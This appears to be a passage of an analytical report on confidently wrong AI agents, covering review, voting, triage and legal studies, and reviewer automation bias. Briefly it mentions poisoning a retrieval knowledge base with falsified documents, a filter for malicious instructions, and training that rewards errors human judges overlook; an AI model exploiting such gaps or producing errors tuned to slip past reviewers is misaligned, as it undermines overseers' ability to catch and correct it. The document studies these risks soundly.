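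How often confident outputs are wrong depends on the agent and the task. They were often wrong for the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested, which solved about a third of their tasks or fewer but predicted they would solve most of them. Even if a refund agent gets 97% of its confident decisions right, most of its severe errors could still be confident ones.

### How review changes the mix of errors

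Suppose a refund agent takes 1,000 actions. It is confident in 900 of them and gets 3% of those wrong. It is hesitant about the other 100 and gets 40% wrong. Staff review only the actions it is hesitant about and catch 90% of their errors.

| | Actions | Errors before review | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 900 | 27 | 27 |
| Hesitant | 100 | 40 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 67 | 31 |

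Most of the errors are hesitant before the review, but 27 of the 31 that remain afterwards (87%) are confident. If one in ten errors is severe among both confident and hesitant errors, 87% of the severe errors that take effect are also confident. This happens even though confident actions are rarely wrong and confident errors are no more likely to be severe than hesitant ones.

The same can happen even if hesitant errors are more likely to be severe. If 20% of hesitant errors and 10% of confident ones were severe, the agent would make an average of 8 severe hesitant errors and 2.7 severe confident ones. Review would catch all but 0.8 of the hesitant ones, so 77% of the severe errors that took effect would be confident. Hesitant errors would have to be almost seven times as likely as confident ones to be severe before they made up half of the severe errors that took effect.

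In general, if an agent makes C confident errors and H hesitant ones, and reviewers catch a share r of the hesitant ones, the confident share of what remains is

C / (C + (1 − r) × H)

In this example, once reviewers catch about a third of the hesitant errors, more than half of the errors that take effect are confident ones. As reviewers catch more, fewer errors take effect, but a larger share of those are confident. A high share of confident errors among an airline's incidents can therefore mean that its review is working. If the airline concluded that confidence was useless and reviewed 100 actions chosen at random, staff would catch about six errors instead of 36.

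Incident reports are weak evidence that confident errors are more severe. The Air Canada, Cursor and Delta assistants expressed no doubt in the statements that caused trouble, but errors expressed with doubt may rarely reach the public because someone catches them first.

The review process explains why confident errors get through, but not why an agent is confident in a wrong action or why a second check so often fails to change that confidence.

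### Errors that survive a second look

Many checks assume that wrong answers are fragile. If an agent changes its answer when somebody rewords the question or asks it to think again, the change is a warning. But a wrong answer can also stay the same every time. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, illustrates this with a simple feedback model in which each state depends on the one before:

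z(t + 1) = A × z(t) + b + noise

If A = 0.5, b = 1 and we ignore the noise, the state settles at 2, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. If a disturbance pushes it up to 3, it moves to 2.5, then 2.25, and back towards 2. If the correct answer is any number below 1, this system is stable but wrong, and small disturbances won't reveal the error. Okutomi offers the model as an analogy, not a description of how language models work.

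Okutomi looked for such errors by giving GPT-4.1-mini 532 yes-or-no factual questions in 11 fields, including medical statistics, travel and sport. The model answered under three sets of instructions and stated its confidence each time. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Instructions | Answered | Right | Wrong | Wrong with high confidence (cutoff 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
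| Always answer | 532 | 340 | 192 | 112 |
| Decline if the question is too vague | 227 | 169 | 58 | 15 |
| Criticise the answer first, and decline if necessary | 304 | 205 | 99 | 34 |

When the model had to answer, 58% of its errors were confident. Allowing it to decline removed most of its errors and lowered the confident share of the rest to 26%. Reviewing only hesitant actions raises that share, but here it fell because the model could decline any question, including those it would otherwise have answered confidently. The instructions may also have led it to state lower confidence in the answers it still gave, and the published totals don't separate the two effects.

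Letting the model decline vague questions brought this improvement but halved the number of right answers, and an airline whose agent behaved this way would have to pass more than half of its cases to staff. Self-criticism kept more of the right answers but left 34 confident errors. It improved results most for medical and social statistics and worsened them for entertainment, literature and technical standards, as measured by squared error with a fixed penalty for declining.

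Okutomi then tested whether confident errors are fragile inside a model. GPT-4.1-mini's internal states are not public, so the test used three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Okutomi added small random changes to the numbers that represent a question's words and measured how far the model's internal state moved in response, as a ratio:

sensitivity = size of the change in the internal state / size of the change in the input

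Sensitivity did not clearly differ between 40 questions that GPT-4.1-mini had answered confidently but wrongly and 40 that it had answered confidently and correctly. If confident errors were fragile, sensitivity should have been higher for the wrong answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 17.1 for the wrong answers and 16.8 for the right ones, and the gaps in the other two models were no larger. Rewording 12 questions of each kind, in two of the models, gave a similar result.

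The study's design weakens this evidence for stable errors. GPT-4.1-mini made the errors, but Okutomi measured sensitivity in other models, which may have answered the same questions correctly. The samples for two of the three models were also so small that the study could have missed a difference of about half a standard deviation. Okutomi chose the questions without independent raters and did not grade how severe the errors were. The study makes stable miscalibration a reasonable hypothesis and gives no sign that confident errors are especially fragile, but it can't show how many of them are stable.

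The self-critical instructions made the internal states less sensitive in all three models, by 40% in Llama-3.1-8B. The feedback model shows that a system can become steadier without becoming more accurate, so lower sensitivity isn't necessarily an improvement, though an operator might take it for one.

### Why voting doesn't remove shared errors

Asking several copies of an agent and following the majority is a natural defence against errors. If each copy is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong with probability

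3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Suppose that 30% of the errors are common-cause errors, which all the copies make together because they read the same outdated policy. In 1.5% of cases (30% of 5%), every vote is wrong, and adding more votes can't help. The table assumes that the copies make the rest of their errors independently.

| Votes | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if 30% are shared |
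|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.5% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 1.5% |

Voting also makes the remaining errors look more certain. An operator who measures confidence by the share of votes will see three votes out of three for every common-cause error. In this example, common-cause errors are 30% of one agent's errors but about 80% of the errors left after three votes. Like review, voting removes the errors that show some sign of doubt.

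In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make a much more optimistic claim. They report that a system built from models that are wrong 5% of the time makes 3.4 errors per million actions, which is the Six Sigma standard in manufacturing. The system, developed at the AI company Lyzr, divides a task into small actions and gives each one to several inexpensive models. A program groups answers with similar meanings, and another model picks the best answer from the largest group. If the first five answers don't produce a clear winner, the system collects more, up to 13.

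The calculation behind this figure assumes that errors are independent. Patel and colleagues also give a formula for correlated errors:

error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × p

Here p is the error rate of one model, and ρ is the correlation between two models' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The paper reports a correlation of 0.42 for repeated use of one model, 0.18 with more random variation in its answers, and about 0.08 for models from different developers. Even at 0.08, the last term is 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than a thousand times the claimed rate.

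The paper's claim that 11 votes could meet the standard with a correlation as high as 0.99 comes from an algebra mistake. Solving the formula correctly for 13 votes gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005. With 11 votes, even independent errors would give an error rate of 5.8 per million, so no positive correlation would meet the standard.

The figure of 4,000 per million is an upper limit because it assumes that whenever errors coincide, all the models make them together. If different pairs of models shared different errors, voting would work better. Wrong answers must also match to win a vote, which happens less often when many wrong answers are possible than when the only choice is whether to pay a refund. But the correlation between pairs isn't enough to calculate how often the whole group fails together, so it can't support a claim of 3.4 per million.

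Extra votes don't solve the problem, because the system requests them only when the first answers disagree, and models that share a false premise agree immediately. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct systematic errors. In their tests, voting failed when a task was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge that none of the models had. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model failed together so often that engineers could not multiply their separate reliabilities.

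An airline would gain more from checking different evidence than from getting answers from more models. Comparing the date of the agent's policy document with that of the current version could reveal an error that 13 models would all make if they read the old document.

### Confidence about a step and its unseen consequences

An agent may be confident because it is right about the question it considered, yet cause harm through something it didn't consider. Suppose a customer asks to cancel an outbound flight. The agent finds the correct booking, and there is a 98% chance that it has understood the request. If the airline's software also cancels the return flight in one out of ten such cases, the chance that the whole action is right is only 88% (0.98 × 0.90). An agent that reports 98% confidence is well calibrated about the request but overconfident about the result.

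Wu's personal assistant made an error of this kind when it silenced its own messages by writing an ordinary note in a control file.

This mechanism could make confident errors more severe than hesitant ones, though the effect of review doesn't depend on that difference. Deleting a file or cancelling a booking is a simple step that an agent usually gets right, but many other things may depend on that file or booking. A difficult calculation may produce more hesitation and affect only one customer. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence so far comes from individual cases and a related problem in medical advice.

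ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, appeared in January 2026. Days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it judged the urgency of medical problems, a task called triage (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included measurements such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and gender, whether access to care was difficult, and whether the message contained a remark that might sway the answer. In each of the resulting 960 prompts, the system had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department.

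The system underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). Those 64 responses came from only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma scenario accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The patient's laboratory results, when provided, showed signs that breathing was beginning to fail, including a raised carbon dioxide level. The system mentioned the warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

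In the ketoacidosis scenario, the system recommended emergency care in all 16 responses based on symptoms alone. When it also had laboratory results, it did not recommend emergency care in 5 of 16. Some of its explanations called the patient's current measurements reassuring while noting that the condition could get worse. The system had identified the illness but misjudged its likely course.

Ramaswamy and colleagues later tested the system on four emergencies with well-known symptoms: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. The researchers concluded that the system recognised classic emergencies but failed when urgency depended on how an illness would develop. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the failures came from only one or two scenarios. The later tests may also have used a different version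 of the system.

The 52% figure needs the same caution. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark for medical triage, cites it as the rate at which ChatGPT Health underestimates clear emergencies. The rate across all six emergency scenarios is 17%, and nearly all of those failures come from one asthma patient. A reviewer quoted in the original study's *Peer Review File* (2026) also pointed out that most of the variations barely changed the answers, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer independent tests.

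Other chatbots did much better in psychiatric emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the 15 systems underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), rating each at the second most urgent level. Their explanations often described the patient as deteriorating badly but cited the absence of a familiar danger sign such as suicidal intent, which resembles the asthma case.

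All these systems gave advice rather than taking action. Their failures show how a system can notice the relevant facts and still misjudge the consequences, but not how often agents do this.

### Rare cases that look like common ones

A model may also make confident errors in serious cases because it was trained on too few of them. One reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study suggested this explanation, and the researchers accepted it as possible. Among cases with only one correct answer, the system was right in 93% of those that could wait weeks and 77% of those that needed a doctor within two days, but only 48% of emergencies and 35% of cases suitable for home care.

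Rarity in the training data doesn't explain all of these results. The system recognised every classic emergency, even though people surely ask about minor complaints more often than about torn aortas. For home-care cases, adding measurements raised accuracy from 5% to 66%, so many of the errors may have come from caution when information was missing. How often medical texts describe a condition may matter more than how often people have it, but the study didn't test that.

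When severe errors are rare, an agent can make them confidently even if it has learned the correct probabilities. Suppose 10,000 cancellation requests look identical to the agent, but in ten of them, cancelling would permanently destroy a ticket. The agent cancels each time, stating a 99.9% probability that cancelling is safe. That matches the share of safe requests, so the agent is perfectly calibrated, yet it makes all ten severe errors with 99.9% confidence.

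Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, proves a more general result about expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual rates. Let p be the probability that a system gives to a case being dangerous, and let y be 1 if it is dangerous and 0 if it isn't. With N cases sorted into bins, the calibration error over all of them, known as the pooled error, is

ECE = (1/N) × Σ over bins |Σ over cases in the bin (p − y)|

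The proof takes three steps.

1. For a dangerous case that the system misses, y is 1 and p is close to 0. The difference p − y is therefore close to −1 and can never be larger than 1 in size.
2. Each missed case can add at most 1/N to the pooled error, so m missed cases can add at most m/N.
3. If m stays the same while the number of ordinary cases grows, m/N approaches zero. The system's confidence that each missed case was safe, 1 − p, stays where it was.

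A system that is well calibrated on ordinary cases can have a pooled calibration error arbitrarily close to zero even if it is confident in every case it misses. Ten missed cases add at most 0.01 to the error among 1,000 requests, and at most 0.00001 among a million.

Biswas found a real example in a program that screens documents for malicious instructions. Its pooled calibration error was 0.06, which looks good, but its error on the malicious documents alone was 0.91. Only 60 of the 838 documents were malicious, so even a very large error on them had little effect on the average. Biswas calls the average of 1 − p over missed cases "severity", but it measures confidence, not harm.

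The 0.91 shows that the program gave almost no warning about the documents that mattered, but it doesn't prove that the program's probabilities were badly calibrated. Any score looks overconfident if researchers examine only the cases in which the unlikely outcome occurred. Even the perfectly calibrated agent that gives every refund 70% confidence has an average confidence of 70% in its failures.

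To avoid destroying the ten irreplaceable tickets, the airline's agent needs information that distinguishes those requests from the others, such as whether the airline can restore each ticket.

### Tests of confidence against severity

Testing whether confident errors are more severe requires a confidence score and a severity grade for each error. The closest published test is again in medicine. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) built 4,041 simulated conversations between nurses and patients from the records of real emergency-department visits. Eleven models read finished conversations and scored each level of the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The highest of the five scores served as the model's confidence.

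Zhu and colleagues defined severe under-triage as assigning urgency level 4 or 5 to a patient whose recorded level was 1 or 2. Among models that made at least ten such errors, most were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made these errors. They were also the two best at telling urgency levels apart, so low confidence may become a better warning of severe errors as models become more capable, though two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

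The comparison is also between severe errors and correct answers, but testing whether confident errors are more severe requires comparing severe errors with mild ones. A model might be equally confident in its correct answers, mild errors and severe errors, in which case its confidence would not help detect errors or predict their severity.

The models also did poorly overall, assigning too low an urgency to between 34% and 62% of patients. The recorded urgency levels were human judgements, and in a study of more than five million visits that Zhu and colleagues cite, about a third of such judgements were wrong by that study's definition. Some apparent model errors may therefore be errors in the records.

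ChatGPT Health also stated its confidence, which averaged 79.3% when its advice was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, according to the *Peer Review File*. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, this would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.61, a weak signal. When the researchers compared responses to the same scenario, they found no significant link between confidence and accuracy, and concluded that the system's confidence was uninformative.

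That conclusion is a little too strong. Responses to the same scenario varied little, which made a link hard to detect, and the uncertainty range included fairly strong links in either direction. Slightly lower confidence on scenarios that the system tended to get wrong could also be somewhat useful, because an operator could send such cases to a person. The analysis also grouped all errors together, although in cases with one correct answer, 119 of the 162 errors overstated the urgency, which is usually less dangerous than missing an emergency.

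A study of building regulations offers some evidence against the idea that errors gather where the stakes are highest. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, wrote 150 questions about British building rules and weighted each by its consequences: 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance and 1 for general matters. A question-answering system looked up the rules and answered. He then compared the ordinary error rate with a weighted one:

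tilt = (total weight of wrong answers / total weight of all questions) − ordinary error rate

A positive tilt means that errors fall more often on questions with serious consequences. The tilt averaged +0.005, or half a percentage point, over 97 runs. Of the 95 runs with full records, 87 had a 95% confidence interval that included zero, and the other eight had one entirely above zero.

The questions left little room for a larger effect. Their weights add up to 386, so at least 86 of the 150 must concern life safety. Even if every error had fallen on those questions, weighting would have raised the error rate by only about 17%. The actual increase was about 4%. Many runs also used deliberately falsified documents or filters that refused most questions, so their errors don't represent ordinary use. The weights depend on the subject of a question, not the size of the mistake, so a staircase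 a few millimetres too narrow counts the same as one half the required width.

The result from He is therefore modest evidence that this system wasn't much worse at safety questions. The study doesn't test whether confident errors are more severe, because it didn't compare confidence across the three weights.

He measured confidence separately by asking the system to rate its answers from 1 to 5. With unaltered documents, it gave the top rating to 405 of 427 answers, and 91% of those were right. That leaves about 35 wrong answers with the top rating. Since only 22 answers had a lower rating, at least 60% of all the errors must have had the top rating, before anyone had reviewed the answers. When a system is confident in almost everything, most of its errors will be confident ones, and so will most of its severe errors unless those are concentrated among the few answers with lower confidence.

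No published study appears to have compared how confident agents that act on other systems are in their severe and mild failures. Rabanser and colleagues recorded both confidence and rule violations in τ-bench's simulated airline, but used them to measure separate aspects of reliability. Their test was also too small to settle the question. If 20% of confident failures and 10% of hesitant ones were severe, researchers would need about 200 failures of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agent that fails a fifth of the time would need at least 2,000 graded runs to produce that many failures, and the test had at most 130 per model. An airline could collect enough runs from its own logs, but it would also have to grade a sample of the hesitant decisions that staff had stopped. Otherwise, the agent's errors would look more confident than they were, because the hesitant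 ones that staff caught would be missing.

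## How failure rates and confident errors affect trust and review

Airline staff can check an agent's refunds before the money goes out, but each check takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Whether the agent still saves time overall depends on how long a check takes, how often the agent fails, and the catch rate, which is the share of its errors that staff stop in time.

### When an unreliable agent still saves time

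Suppose an employee needs 10 minutes to handle a refund by hand and 4 minutes to check one that the agent has prepared. If the check reveals a failure, the employee redoes the refund in another 10 minutes. A failure that the check misses takes 110 minutes of staff time, because somebody later has to answer the complaint, find the mistake and recover the money. The average time per refund is then

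v + f × (c × r + (1 − c) × m)

where v is the checking time, f the failure rate, c the catch rate, r the time to repair a failure that staff catch, and m the time to deal with one they miss. The agent saves time if the total is below 10 minutes.

If the agent fails on 10% of refunds and checks catch every failure, each refund takes 5 minutes, half as long as without the agent. If the checks catch 80% of failures, each refund takes 7 minutes. If they catch only 50%, it takes 10, so the agent saves no time. Without any checks, each refund would take 11 minutes.

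In this example, staff check every refund because any of them could be wrong. Now suppose the agent fails only on itineraries with several airlines. These make up 20 of every 100 refunds, the agent gets half of them wrong, and staff can recognise them at a glance. The table assumes that checks catch every failure.

| 100 refunds, ten failures | Minutes checking | Minutes repairing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
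| Staff do everything by hand | | | 1,000 |
| Any refund may be wrong, so staff check all 100 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Only 20 recognisable refunds may be wrong, so staff check those | 80 | 100 | 180 |

Both agents fail 10% of the time, but the predictable one needs about a third as much staff time. The difference grows when checks take longer. If a check took 9 minutes, the unpredictable agent would save nothing, while the predictable one would still save 720 of the 1,000 minutes.

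Staff could also use the agent's confidence to choose which refunds to check, if it ranks failures well enough. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, with an AUROC of 0.60, staff must check about 83 of the 100 refunds to catch nine of the ten failures. This takes about 530 minutes, including the time spent on the failure they miss, which is longer than checking everything. The total falls to about 400 minutes with an AUROC of 0.84 and 290 with 0.95. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested scored between 0.51 and 0.64, so an airline with a similar agent would do better to ignore its confidence and check every refund.

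A person quoted in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* complained that an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong creates a permanent "fact-check tax". Users have to check the correct answers too, because they can't tell which ones are wrong.

### How many errors reviewers catch

People tend to accept what an automated system recommends and to discount evidence against it. Aviation researchers first described this tendency, known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, such as when an employee approves the wrong amount because the agent proposed it, and errors of omission, such as when an employee overlooks a skipped identity check because the agent didn't flag it.

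An experiment described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests how low catch rates can be. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

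| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is roughly the share of wrong suggestions that the radiologists caught. Even the most experienced group caught fewer than half. At the refund desk, a catch rate that low would make the agent slower than working by hand. The figures don't transfer directly, because the product was simulated and its suggestions were wrong unusually often. They also don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without help.

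*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below its baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. (The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.) A reviewer who sees wrong advice may therefore do worse than one who sees none.

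Reviewers also catch fewer errors when correcting them takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. An airline that lets staff approve a refund with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it can expect staff to approve more refunds that they should have rejected.

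Studies of people who supervise agents are newer and smaller. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a technology company an agent that operates a web browser. The participants ran three tasks at once and could watch the agent, read its log and take over. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the participants and the agent got a wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium's annual pass. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which showed three items in the basket when there were only two.

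The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy in judging the agent's answers barely changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than users of the old interface. With 12 participants, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. Still, a company that judged the new interface by its staff's speed and confidence would have wrongly concluded that it improved review.

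*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared visible and silent failures. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes wrote code that failed an automatic check, and sometimes wrote faulty code that passed. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the check failed. When it passed, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Many had checked the code, but only in general ways that could not have exposed the fault, and some found evidence of it but misread it. Time spent reviewing is therefore a poor measure of how many faults reviewers catch.

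### Rare errors, plausible errors and too many requests

Reviewers can become less careful as an agent becomes more reliable. At 4 minutes a check, one employee can review about 100 refunds a day. If the agent fails on 10% of them, the employee sees ten failures a day and expects to find more. If it fails on 0.1%, the employee sees one failure about every two working weeks, and may have stopped looking by the time it appears. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people before their experiment. One described checking a system at first, then deciding that it was doing a good job and could work alone.

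Suppose the agent's failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, but staff catch only 20% of its errors instead of 80% because they no longer expect them. The share of refunds that go out wrong drops from 2% to 0.8%. That is a 2.5-fold improvement for the airline, although the agent's failure rate fell tenfold. These catch rates are invented, and an operator would have to measure its own at each failure rate.

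The errors that remain may also be harder to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards output that looks correct to human judges, so its errors will tend to be ones people overlook. The paper is about AI-written research, where quality is hard to judge. The argument is weaker for refunds, because a record of the fare and the payment can show whether the amount was right. Review also removes the errors that show some sign of doubt and leaves the confident ones.

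Reviewers can also have too many requests to check carefully. To check 10,000 refunds a day at 4 minutes each, the airline would need 83 people working eight-hour shifts. If it employs ten, they have 29 seconds per refund. Approving each action separately adds to the load, because a refund with six tool calls would generate six requests, nearly all of them harmless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and should supervise the work as it happens. That would help them catch mistakes that a finished refund may not reveal, such as opening the wrong passenger's record. But it takes more attention per run, so the airline would probably have to reserve it for a few kinds of action.

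*Trusting the Tool* summarises two remedies from earlier research. The first is to explain the AI's answer, which can make people rely on AI too much but helps when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task. For a refund, a link to the fare rule in force would be more useful than a paragraph of reasoning. The second is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. An employee who worked out each refund first would be much less influenced by the agent's answer, but would also spend the 10 minutes that the agent was meant to save. An airline could reserve this for large refunds or a random sample.

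Telling staff about automation bias is cheaper, but it doesn't give them more than 29 seconds to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which already requires people who oversee high-risk AI systems to remain aware that they may rely on the output too much.

### Confident errors in Indian contract law

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) measured confident errors in law, where users may face penalties for relying on them. In early 2026 they gave 60 short cases in Indian contract law to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI through their public websites and apps. They based the cases on established judgments but removed names, dates and places so that the systems couldn't recognise them. Each system had to give a verdict, cite the legal authority for it and rate its confidence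 from 1 to 10.

Their main measure is the high-confidence error rate, or HCER:

HCER = wrong verdicts with confidence of 9 or 10 / all cases

| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts out of 60 | 53 (88.3%) | 46 (76.7%) | 41 (68.3%) |
| Wrong verdicts | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| HCER | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |
| Confident share of the wrong verdicts | 57% | 64% | 100% |

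The last row, calculated from the published counts, shows that all 19 of Meta AI's wrong verdicts came with a confidence of 9 or 10. A lawyer who checked only verdicts with a confidence below 9 would have caught none of them.

HCER is easy to misread because it combines accuracy with confidence. ChatGPT had the highest average confidence of the three systems, 9.4, but the lowest HCER, because it was wrong less often. A system that rated its confidence 10 out of 10 every time and got 95% of cases right would have an HCER of 5%, better than all three, even though its ratings would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. John and colleagues therefore present HCER as a measure of risk, not calibration. The results also depend on the instructions, which told each system to act as a senior jurist of Supreme Court rank and give a definitive verdict. The researchers acknowledge that this may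 have raised the systems' confidence.

Ten of the cases concerned a 2018 law that made courts more likely to order a party to carry out a contract rather than pay damages. In one, a buyer hired someone else to complete a deal and sued the seller for the cost without giving written notice. The law requires at least 30 days' notice, but Perplexity invented a seven-day period. In another, Meta AI treated a disputed point about older contracts as settled, with a confidence of 10, although the Supreme Court had recalled the ruling that seemed to settle it.

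John and colleagues suggest that the many judgments from before 2018 outweigh the newer law in the systems' answers, a hypothesis they call precedent overfitting, but the evidence for it is thin. ChatGPT got seven of the ten cases on the newer law right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five, but each system did only one case better in the preceding group of ten, which covered damages and contract terms. Meta AI also made 14 of its 19 errors in the other 50 cases, so its confident errors were mostly about long-established law.

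John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about their habits but never showed them the 60 verdicts. The study therefore didn't test whether students know when legal AI is wrong, which is the question in the paper's subtitle, and nobody knows how many of the confident errors the students would have caught.

In the survey, 52.6% of students said they verified AI output only sometimes, though about 79% had come across a court case that an AI had made up, and 42% had done so several times. About 82% knew that submitting an invented case could put them in contempt of court, while 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. The students came from a convenience sample and described their own behaviour, so they may check less often than they say.

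### Trust after a visible failure

Students who had come across invented cases several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had never come across one. John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences make students more careful. It is just as plausible that careful students find more invented cases because they check citations, and a survey taken at one point in time can't show which explanation is right.

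The interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues support the first explanation, at least for some people. One participant said a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking. The researchers could not tell from the interviews whether such vigilance lasts.

Trust based on visible failures can also rise for the wrong reason. Suppose an airline's agent fails visibly on 8% of refunds, with an error message, and silently on 2%, by paying the wrong amount. An update then removes all the visible failures but none of the silent ones. Staff check less because the agent no longer seems to fail, but it still pays the wrong amount on 2% of refunds. The airline can correct this impression by auditing a random sample of refunds and telling staff what it finds.

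Too little trust is also a problem. *Trusting the Tool* notes that frequent false alarms can lead people to stop using an automated aid. An employee who redoes every refund by hand after one embarrassing failure loses the benefit of the 90% that the agent got right.

### Whether stated uncertainty helps

If people adjust their trust in an agent only after a visible failure has done damage, an agent that admits doubt in advance might serve them better. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) draw on earlier studies to argue that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check correct ones that sound hesitant. If an agent hedges on everything, people can't use its hedging to decide which answers to check.

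So stated confidence moves reviewers' attention, and whether this helps depends on where the errors are. Suppose staff who read all refunds with equal care catch 80% of failures. Given confidence scores, they study the low-confidence refunds and catch 95% of the failures there, but skim the others and catch only 40%. If h is the share of failures with low confidence, the overall catch rate is

0.95 × h + 0.40 × (1 − h)

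This exceeds 80% only if at least 73% of the failures have low confidence. If scores below 9 count as low, 43% of ChatGPT's failures in the legal study had low confidence, compared with 36% of Perplexity's and none of Meta AI's. Reviewers who behaved as in this example would catch about 64%, 60% and 40% of the errors, respectively, which is fewer than if they had never seen the scores. Skimming would save them time, which may be worth it when a missed error does little harm.

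An airline should therefore measure how well its agent's confidence scores separate failures from successes before showing the scores to staff. It is unlikely to find this information in developers' documents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

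### What users and companies report

In one week in December 2025, Anthropic used a version of its Claude assistant to interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Claude also sorted their answers into categories. Users could raise several concerns, and the most common was unreliability, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%.

Anthropic also compared five benefits of AI with the corresponding harms. Decision-making was the only pair in which more people mentioned the harm. Some 37% of respondents said that unreliable AI gets in the way of good decisions, while 22% said that AI helps them decide better. Of those who mentioned the harm, 79% had experienced it themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability first-hand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions.

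The respondents were active users, so the sample largely misses people who gave up on AI because of its errors. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns. The percentages show how many respondents raised a problem and are only weak evidence of how often their assistants fail.

Companies have mostly confined agents to work where failures matter less. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders (Fortune, 2025), 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks and 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore work. Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software, sponsored the survey. Another vendor, the communications company Sinch, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers. According to *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, 74% of the enterprises had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch, as had 81%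 of those with the most mature governance. Companies that monitor their agents closely may notice more failures, so the higher rate probably doesn't mean that better governance causes them.

A more recent survey suggests companies are becoming more cautious. The technology publication VentureBeat asks its readers whether they let agents make certain changes to live production systems after automated tests but without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents allowed this in August 2026 or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. In August, 32% already allowed it. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

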